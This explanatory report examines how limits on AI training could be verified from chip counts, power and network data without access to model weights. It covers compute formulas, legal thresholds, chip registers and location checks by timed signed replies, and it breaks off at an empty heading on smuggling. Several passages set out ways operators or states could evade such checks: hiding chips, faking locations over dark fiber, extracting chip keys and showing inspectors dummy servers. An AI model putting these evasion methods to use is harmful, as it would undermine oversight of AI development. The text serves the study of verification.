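# How far limits on AI can be verified from chips, power and network data, without access to model weights

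## What an AI limit restricts, and what can be observed without the weights

The AI models that governments now discuss limiting are computer programs built around a very large set of numbers, called weights. The weights and the model's code together determine the model's output for a given input, and anyone who has a copy of both can run the model. Developers produce the weights through training, in which they feed text or other data through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, and adjust the weights slightly. They repeat this many times, usually on thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer questions or write software is called inference, and it does not change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than the original training.

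A law or treaty that limits AI needs an inspector to check compliance. The inspector may be a rival state, an international body or a regulator. The operator is the party that runs the data center. Researchers often call the inspector the "verifier" and the operator the "prover". Operators have good reason to keep inspectors away from the weights, since a copy of the weights works as well as the original. They have less to lose from sharing a list of their data centers, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues is less directly useful to competitors or adversaries. Researchers are therefore interested in evidence from outside the model: how many chips there are, where they are, how much power they draw and what passes over their network cables.

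On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. It does not name a limit on computation or specify what those experts would examine.

### How much computation training takes

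The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Passing one token forward through the model costs about 2 FLOP per weight. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much again, so the total comes to about 6 FLOP per weight per token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, give the rule as

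C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights in use for each token and D the number of tokens. Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, activate only part of their weights for any one token, and only the active part counts toward N.

The rule is crude but gives a close estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to roughly 15.6 trillion tokens of training data. This is about 6 percent lower than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a detailed calculation that includes the extra computation needed for very long texts.

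By the same arithmetic, a 1,000-token answer from this model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a data-center chip with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could do that in less than a second. Erben and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning step for Tülu 405B, a model of the same size, takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the original training. But by the time a 405-billion-weight model has processed some 47 trillion tokens for its users, inference has used as much computation as training did, so a large total does not by itself show that anyone trained a model.

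To apply the rule directly, an inspector would need N and D, which developers may regard as trade secrets. The inspector could instead estimate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, their running time and the share of peak speed they achieve.

### The limits and their numbers

Most existing and proposed limits set a threshold on training compute. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 used such thresholds to trigger reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023), but a later order rescinded it on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union's AI Act has a threshold in force, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page gives the current wording. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,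 2025) sets the strictest numerical limits, in a draft treaty that no state has adopted. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction.

| Instrument | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if mainly on biological sequence data | Developer reports to the government |
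| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second | Owner reports its existence, location and computing power |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Law presumes "high impact capabilities" and adds duties |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |
| MIRI draft | Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibition |
| MIRI draft | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
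| MIRI draft | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen below the American threshold, but it is nearly four times above the European one and 38 times above MIRI's prohibition. The American and European thresholds forbid nothing. A developer that crosses the European one must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can amend the threshold as methods and hardware improve. Scher and colleagues deliberately set MIRI's prohibition below the leading models of 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms (China's DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). They count between 50 and 100 models that were already above it by mid-2025. Many of those have public weights, which a treaty cannot recall, so the draft treaty has a separate, lower cap of 10²³ FLOP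 on post-training, meaning any further training of an existing model. For a model with 405 billion weights, that allows about 41 billion tokens of post-training.

These totals depend on what the law counts. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Erben and colleagues would leave out experiments that the developer discards and the computation used to generate artificial training data with another model. They concede that a recital of the AI Act supports counting the artificial data. The same chips run all of this work, so an inspector who measures hardware from outside gets one total and cannot sort it into the legal categories without the operator's help.

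A cap on cluster size is the easiest limit to check by inspection because it restricts a physical object. It also supports the cap on training by slowing large runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a fast 8-bit number format, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the cluster cap by accident. The American reporting threshold for clusters was far higher, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Chips in separate buildings can work together over a fast enough connection, so MIRI's draft treats machines with more than 25 gigabits per second between them as a single cluster.

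An agreement could go further and ban all new training, allowing only inference on existing models. The inspector would then have to distinguish even small training runs from inference, on chips that can do both. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, by contrast, it may be enough to show that an operator's chips could not have done that much computation in the time available.

The last kind of limit forbids a capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), comes closest to this in current American policy, though it too forbids nothing. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model", and developers may then voluntarily give the government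 early access. Such tests require running the model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Limits are set on compute instead because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders might be able to measure it. MIRI, in its *Summary* of earlier work on verification, calls compute a useful but imperfect proxy.

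### Accurate declarations and complete ones

Verification usually starts with a declaration, in which the operator states what chips it has, where they are and what they are doing. The inspector then has to check separately whether the declaration is accurate and whether it is complete.

Baker and colleagues organize verification around this division. The inspector checks accuracy by confirming that the declared models and outputs were produced as the operator states, and checks completeness by ruling out large uses of undeclared compute. Undeclared compute can be on declared clusters, for instance when chips listed as serving customers train a model at night, or on clusters the operator has never mentioned, whether these stand alone or occupy part of a known data center. Erben and colleagues find the same two concerns in European law, where a developer might understate the compute used for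 a model or fail to report the model at all.

The two failures can occur independently. An operator might list every chip it owns but report that a cluster is running inference when it is training a new model. Another might describe three permitted training runs truthfully but leave out a second building.

To check the accuracy of a developer's figures, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing estimates. The regulator asks for one figure from chip usage and another from the 6ND rule, and can derive a third from energy consumption. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than ten as evidence of a violation. This test is loose, because a developer that understated one of its figures fivefold would pass. So would one that invented a consistent set of numbers, since the developer supplies the figures. Erben and colleagues acknowledge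 this second weakness and conclude that direct verification would need access to the hardware.

Completeness is harder to verify, because checking the declared items doesn't reveal what is missing from the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to use verified entries as evidence of completeness. The data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, the inspector verifies the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. This covers only the chips in the register, so it works only if someone has established how many chips the operator really has.

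### What counts as evidence without the weights

Evidence is weight-free if an inspector can collect and interpret it without reading the weights or rerunning the model. Chip counts and locations qualify, as do measurements of electrical power and of the volume and timing of network traffic. Telemetry also qualifies. It consists of readings of a chip's activity, such as memory use and clock speed, that do not show the data being processed. Recomputation, which repeats a sample of the declared work to check its result, does not qualify because the weights have to be present in some secured machine. Tests of a model's capabilities do not qualify for the same reason.

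*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a design that shows what an inspector can gain by using the weights. (Chinchilla is a language model whose training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.) In this design, software built into each chip interrupts the chip's work at random moments and copies any weights in its memory to the operator's storage. The chip also computes a hash of that copy and keeps it for the inspector. A hash is a short string of digits that changes if the data change, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load false weights just beforehand.

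The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. For every hash an inspector finds, the operator must produce a transcript that leads to it. The two sides then check, while protecting the operator's secrets, that retraining from the transcript would have produced the hashed weights. Chip-producing states track chip sales so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

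Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100s and secretly does a 30-day training run of 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount used to train Google's language model PaLM. At full speed the run occupies about 990 chips, or 1 percent of the stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one snapshot from it. A chip drawn at random therefore holds such a snapshot with a probability q of about 0.0094, and the chance that none of s randomly drawn chips holds one is (1 − q)ˢ. To bring that chance below 10 percent, the inspector must examine about 245 chips a month, or close to 3,000 a year. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. This would require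 about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Besides the size of a training run, a transcript that passes the check can show what kind of data went in and what fraction of the training used reinforcement learning. It also allows tests of the resulting model. Measurements of power or traffic cannot supply this additional evidence. However, the design requires monitoring software on the operator's chips, along with security features that many chips already sold do not have. The inspector never needs to see the weights in readable form, but the evidence still consists of copied weights, and the test still involves repeating part of the training. A state that rejects any foreign role in handling its weights could therefore reject this design too.

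Shavit also acknowledges that the design does not cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of existing models, and that it has no straightforward way to distinguish a chip training a model from one simulating the climate. Until someone solves that last problem, some chips have to stay exempt from the logging.

An inspector can record fingerprints of network traffic without the model weights, but checking them against declared workloads probably requires the weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which the inspector captures all traffic into and out of a data center and stores a hash of it with the time. Later, on request, the operator demonstrates that its declared workloads correspond to the hashed traffic. A hash matches only if every bit matches, and the natural way to show that a declared job produced exactly those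 outputs is recomputation, which means running the job again with the same weights. The scheme also excludes undeclared chips, so even if every hash matched, the inspector would need another way to learn how many chips the operator has.

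## From a chip count to a ceiling on training compute

An inspector who knows how many chips an operator has can calculate the most training those chips could have done:

Cₘₐₓ = n × p × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, u the utilization (the share of peak speed that a workload achieves) and t the time in seconds.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis had about that much computing power in September 2024. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. If the chips run at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, the total is

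100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is three times the reporting threshold in the rescinded American order and 31 times the European threshold. It is also about 60 percent of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run.

### How each factor moves the answer

Operators rarely own just one kind of chip, so n is usually given in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts each chip to this unit by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on manufacturers' specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from them.

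Peak speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. With fewer bits, each number is less exact, but the chip can process more of them per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. An H100 therefore reaches about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. If the law counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, an operator can double its training compute by switching formats, without buying more chips. A chip count does not show which format the operator used.

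Utilization falls below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware breaks down. The 40 percent in the example is an assumption, which a commenter on the forum post *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* also makes for 16-bit training. Scher and colleagues assumed 50 percent for their 8-bit calculation. Neither figure is a maximum, since a skilled operator might do better. An inspector who wants a guarantee has to assume 100 percent, which no operator can exceed.

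The table gives the result for the same 100,000 H100s over the same 90 days.

| Utilization | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100% | 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest. The cluster could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP under every assumption in the table, so this spread hardly matters for that limit. For a cluster of 30,000 H100s, the total would run from 7 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and whether it could exceed the limit would depend on the assumptions.

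An operator can also make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer than 90 days. Over a full year, the cluster in the example could do 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision. The inspector therefore has to calculate the ceiling for the whole period that the agreement covers, or for the time since someone last established what the chips were doing.

### Why the ceiling is loose

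If the ceiling is below the legal limit, the operator cannot have broken the limit with those chips. If the ceiling is above the limit, the inspector has learned only that the operator could have broken it. The chip count and the ceiling are the same whether the cluster spent 90 days training a new model or answering customers' questions.

For large AI companies, the ceiling is far above the compute actually used for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity in December 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, that fleet could do 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about ten times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. But OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research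 share went to experiments and less than half to the final training runs that produce a finished model. If the same was true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the fleet's time, so the ceiling overstates their combined compute by a factor of more than four, and that of any single run by even more. The gap also widens as a company gains customers, because the chips it buys to serve them raise its ceiling even if it trains nothing new.

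An operator can lower the ceiling by proving what some of its chips were doing and subtracting those chip-hours, as in the register that Scher and Thiergart describe. In the example of 100,000 H100s, the operator must account for about two thirds of its chip-hours to bring the ceiling below 10²⁶ FLOP, and 99.7 percent to bring it below MIRI's prohibition at 10²⁴ FLOP. The second figure rises to 99.9 percent if the inspector assumes 8-bit numbers and full utilization.

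### Capping all chips or capping one run

This looseness does not matter if the agreement caps the total number of chips an operator may hold. The inspector compares the count with the cap and does not need to know what the chips do. Such a cap also slows training, as MIRI's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters does. But it restricts inference as much as training. A cap low enough to rule out a forbidden run would also prevent an operator from serving millions of users.

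A cap on the size of one run leaves operators free to own as many chips as they like, so a count can clear only those with very few. Turned around, the formula gives the number of chips that a forbidden run requires:

n = C ÷ (p × u × t)

| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days (16-bit, 40% utilization) | H100s needed for 90 days (8-bit, 100% utilization) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 65 |
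| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 650 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 6,500 |

An operator with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours without changing its chip count.

Scher and Thiergart suggest excluding data centers with only a few AI chips from further checks, but they warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large training run over the connections between them. A state that wanted to evade an agreement would have reason to do this. Under the stricter limits, a single site would be enough. On the assumptions of the worked example, 5,000 H100s can do 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is above the European threshold and 15 times MIRI's prohibition threshold. Verifiers therefore need to count all the chips an operator controls across its buildings. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips in preference to data centers, partly for this reason and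 partly because chips come from a small number of factories.

### How to make and check a count

Outsiders already estimate chip numbers from company accounts. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It uses remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports to split this revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an average price.

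The revenue figures are solid, but the prices are uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, which averages $25,000 each. Epoch AI puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 or 4.2 million at $30,000. Its model's estimate was 4.3 million. For the newer Blackwell generation, the estimate was 2.54 million chips up to October 2025, about 15 percent below the 3 million Huang disclosed.

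Other makers reveal less. Google designs its own chips and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, and the price per chip from the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. It is least confident in its Amazon figures, which rely mainly on one disclosure, analysts' estimates and what is known about Amazon's large data centers.

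Factory inputs provide a separate check on estimates of chip sales. Epoch AI calculates the silicon wafers, packaging capacity and high-speed memory needed to make its estimated number of chips, allowing for defective parts and manufacturing delays, and compares the result with the total supply. If it had seriously overestimated sales, the chips would require more wafers or memory than the industry produced. Customs records help to divide the total among countries. Epoch AI uses them in *AI chips*, an index of its hardware work, to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

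Under an agreement, inspectors could count chips at the factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and as of 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips efficient enough for training. In Shavit's plan, inspectors monitor the production lines, for example with continuous video of key machines. Other plants then cut up the finished wafers and package the chips. There are more of these plants, so each shipment needs a record of who holds it, and the last holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. When a chip reaches its buyer, an international body enters its unique number and owner in a directory. Inspectors later pick chips at random from the directory and check that the owners still have them. To make sure nobody builds a secret factory, states monitor sales of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon.

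Monitoring TSMC would miss Huawei's Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025 and come from a separate manufacturing chain. A complete count at the source would therefore need China's cooperation.

To account for chips that have already left the factory, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues gives states 120 days to locate and inventory their clusters and move them into declared facilities. This inventory records the type, location and quantity of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States must give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chip. Inspectors can visit to check the inventory against the machines. Scher and Thiergart would also have inspectors install security cameras to make sure declared chips stay in the building. They think such inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access.

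A chip register is more useful than an estimate, even when both contain mistakes. If a serial number is missing from a data center, the inspector knows which chip to ask about and who had it last, but if an estimate based on revenue is 15 percent too low, nobody can tell which chips were left out.

### The world stock and the size of the errors

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock had tripled in a year. Some of these chips were not yet running because new chips take time to install. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operating total. The rest did other work, such as selecting the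 posts and advertisements people see on social media.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, equal in capacity to 2 million H100s. If total capacity grows 2.6-fold over 2026, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

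Most of Epoch AI's estimates have 90 percent intervals that extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the middle value. The intervals are narrower for Nvidia. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates sales of 681,000 H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), with an interval from 580,000 to 797,000. For Google's TPU v5e in the same quarter, the estimate is 301,000, with an interval from 184,000 to 443,000. Epoch AI gives no intervals for Amazon's chips and calls its figures for the older ones "more speculative".

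Even far more precise estimates could not rule out a forbidden run. An error of 1 percent in the 2025 stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, twice the cluster in the worked example. In 90 days those chips could do 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the estimate for Grok 4. An error of 3 percent leaves room for 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 325 H100s, which is about one part in 60,000 of the 2025 stock and one part in 160,000 of a stock of 52 million. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the count would have to be accurate to about one part in 600, and no estimate based on sales is close to that accurate. Such estimates are useful for catching a gross omission, such as a state that declares half the chips it has imported.

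Registering only the five biggest owners would not solve this either. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The remaining 29 percent is 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 18,000 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

### Chips that a count can miss

Even if no one smuggles or hides chips, a counting system has gaps, the largest of which is the stock sold before counting began. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, in 2022 alone. An A100 is a little under a third as fast as an H100, so about 1,030 of them, or 0.15 percent of that year's A100 sales, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

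Shavit acknowledges that such chips limit how small a training run inspectors could reliably detect, but expects them to matter less as newer chips outpace them. Nvidia's sales offer some support for this. Epoch AI finds that older generations tend to make up less than half of total computing power about four years after their introduction. But a falling share helps only if the legal limit rises with the performance of the newest chips. Under a fixed limit, 1,030 missing A100s are enough for a violation until they wear out, no matter how many faster chips exist. Old chips also become more useful as methods improve, because reaching a given capability takes fewer FLOP.

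Chips wear out, so an operator can explain missing chips by saying they broke. Epoch AI puts a typical lifespan at three to six years but does not subtract retired chips from its totals, so nobody can tell from sales records whether a chip from 2022 is still in use. Shavit would have inspectors investigate when an operator reports losing a large number of chips, but small, steady losses might not trigger an investigation. If an operator with 100,000 H100s reported 2 percent of them broken each year and secretly kept them running, it would have 2,000 uncounted chips after one year, enough for six runs of 10²⁴ FLOP every 90 days. Scher and colleagues would close this gap by counting broken, defective and surplus chips as working until the treaty body certifies their destruction, and by barring states from destroying chips without oversight. This makes the ceiling too high, which is safer than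 too low, and gives operators a reason to have dead chips certified promptly.

A rule that counts every chip equally doesn't account for faster designs. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for this as long as inspectors know the new chip's real speed in every number format it supports.

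The agreement also has to define an AI chip, and companies can design chips that fall just short of the definition. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* scores chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in their number format. The H100 scores about 15,800. The forecast counts only chips that score at least 4,000 and are also fast for their size. That cutoff was meant for forecasting, but as a legal definition it would have missed the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export rules. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's speed, which gives it a score of about 2,400. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024, equal to 144,000 H100s. Together they could do more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits and 40 percent utilization.

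A lower cutoff would cover the H20, but if it were low enough it would also cover the graphics cards in gaming computers, which some AI developers use. Epoch AI leaves these cards out of its count. Shavit's plan exempts them on principle, because enforcing rules on them would mean policing personal computers. Gaming cards exchange data more slowly than data-center chips do, so they lose much of their speed in a large training run. If each card ran at a tenth of an H100's useful speed, an operator would need 3,250 of them for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and 325,000 for a run of 10²⁶. The exemption is therefore much riskier under a limit as low as MIRI's than under one set at the scale of the largest models.

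## Where the chips are, and whether some are hidden

A chip register lists the address where each chip should be. An inspector still has to confirm that the chip is there and search for unregistered chips. Most research on chip location was prompted by American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly got around the rules.

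### Checking a location by timing a reply

Advanced AI chips contain a cryptographic key, a secret number unique to each chip, with which the chip can sign messages. To check where a chip is, a server at a known location (a landmark) sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance because the number is random. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

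d ≤ c × T ÷ 2

Here d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300 km per millisecond), and T is the round-trip time.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a signed reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 1,500 km away. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia, southern Vietnam or much of Indonesia, but it can't be on the Chinese mainland or on Hainan, the nearest large part of China, which is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. Light travels through glass fiber at only about 200 km per millisecond, which would lower the limit to 1,000 km. But an inspector who wants a guarantee should use the larger figure, because radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light.

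Busy networks, roundabout cables and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. An operator can therefore make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Using several landmarks narrows the possible area, since the chip must lie within the maximum distance from each.

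*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this method on a cloud machine. The measured delays were consistent with the machine's true location and ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world, but not the other two. One of the 169 landmarks that responded gave a physically impossible delay because its registered location was wrong. The method discards a landmark that conflicts with the rest, but an inspector would need to be sure of the landmarks' positions before accusing anyone.

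*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares several ways of locating chips and puts the precision of timed replies at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 meters, but it works poorly inside data centers, and equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals. Timed replies are harder to fake, but an operator could make a chip seem closer than it is by using dark fiber, which is cable that carries no other traffic. Signals arrive sooner on dark fiber than over the public internet, so an inspector who assumed ordinary internet speeds would underestimate the distance. An inspector who uses the speed of light as the limit avoids this error but can only place the chip within a larger circle.

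*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a landmark very near the chip could locate it very precisely. A reply within 0.1 milliseconds, for example, would put the chip within 15 km of the landmark, if the chip can sign its reply that fast. The chip could also take the measurements itself and report only that it is in a permitted area, which would reveal less about the operator.

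Without nearby landmarks, the check can show that a chip has not crossed a distant border, but it can't distinguish a declared data center from an undeclared one 50 km away. This is a problem for a treaty between rival states, because a country might well hide chips on its own territory.

### Stolen keys and silent chips

The method assumes that the key never leaves the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract it. A computer near the landmark could then respond in place of a chip on another continent. They propose recognizing each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. In small tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. An inspector would need to know whether that accuracy holds for hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

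Chips can also fail to respond for innocent reasons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that a chip in transit or in a warehouse cannot respond. A chip that the operator has disconnected from outside networks cannot respond either, even if it is training a model. IAPS suggests that regulators investigate chips that stop reporting. Region locking is stricter: a chip shuts down or slows down when nobody can verify its location. The operator would then lose computing power if a chip stopped reporting, but the chip would need a lock that its owner cannot remove.

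Money is not the main obstacle to verifying where chips are. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is roughly the price of 500 H100s. A demonstration on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks, so an inspector might not need to build many new ones.

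The American debate is about whether chipmakers can add location verification to their chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, through inspections, company statements or timed replies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

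### How remote checks compare with inspections

Counting chips on site shows exactly which building they are in and needs no new technology, though it requires the host state's permission. It also takes far more labor than tracking chips by timing their replies to messages sent over the internet, a method Scher and Thiergart expect to take two to four years to develop.

In *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the costs of methods for locating chips. They also asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods that infer location from nearby networks all failed on security, and some failed on other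 criteria too. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what the two surviving methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than timed replies. Feldgoise still says that timed replies have serious limitations, and would keep inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. On this view, a location check is useful because it shows investigators where to look and makes smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

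This ranking does not apply directly to a treaty. Export officials mostly face private smugglers, and IAPS expects that timed replies combined with a central chip register would make large-scale faking impractical for most non-state adversaries. Under a treaty, the suspected cheater would be a state, which could extract keys in its own laboratories and lay its own cables. Inspections would then be worth more than the simulated cost per chip suggests.

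*AI Chip Smuggling*, from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute (BISI), describes how companies can pass audits by showing inspectors replica servers that do not work, while the real ones are somewhere else. An inspector could catch this by requiring a signed reply from every chip on the spot, which a dummy cannot give. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 version of the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. If operators can predict the date, they can move chips in or out before the inspectors arrive.

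A chip count is most informative when the inspector can compare it with an independent record. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Without the import figure, 86,000 chips would have looked like a complete inventory. The comparison does not show where the other 50,000 are, and nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any.

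Even a correct location does not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. An inspector enforcing a limit on training would still need to check both the user and the workload.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

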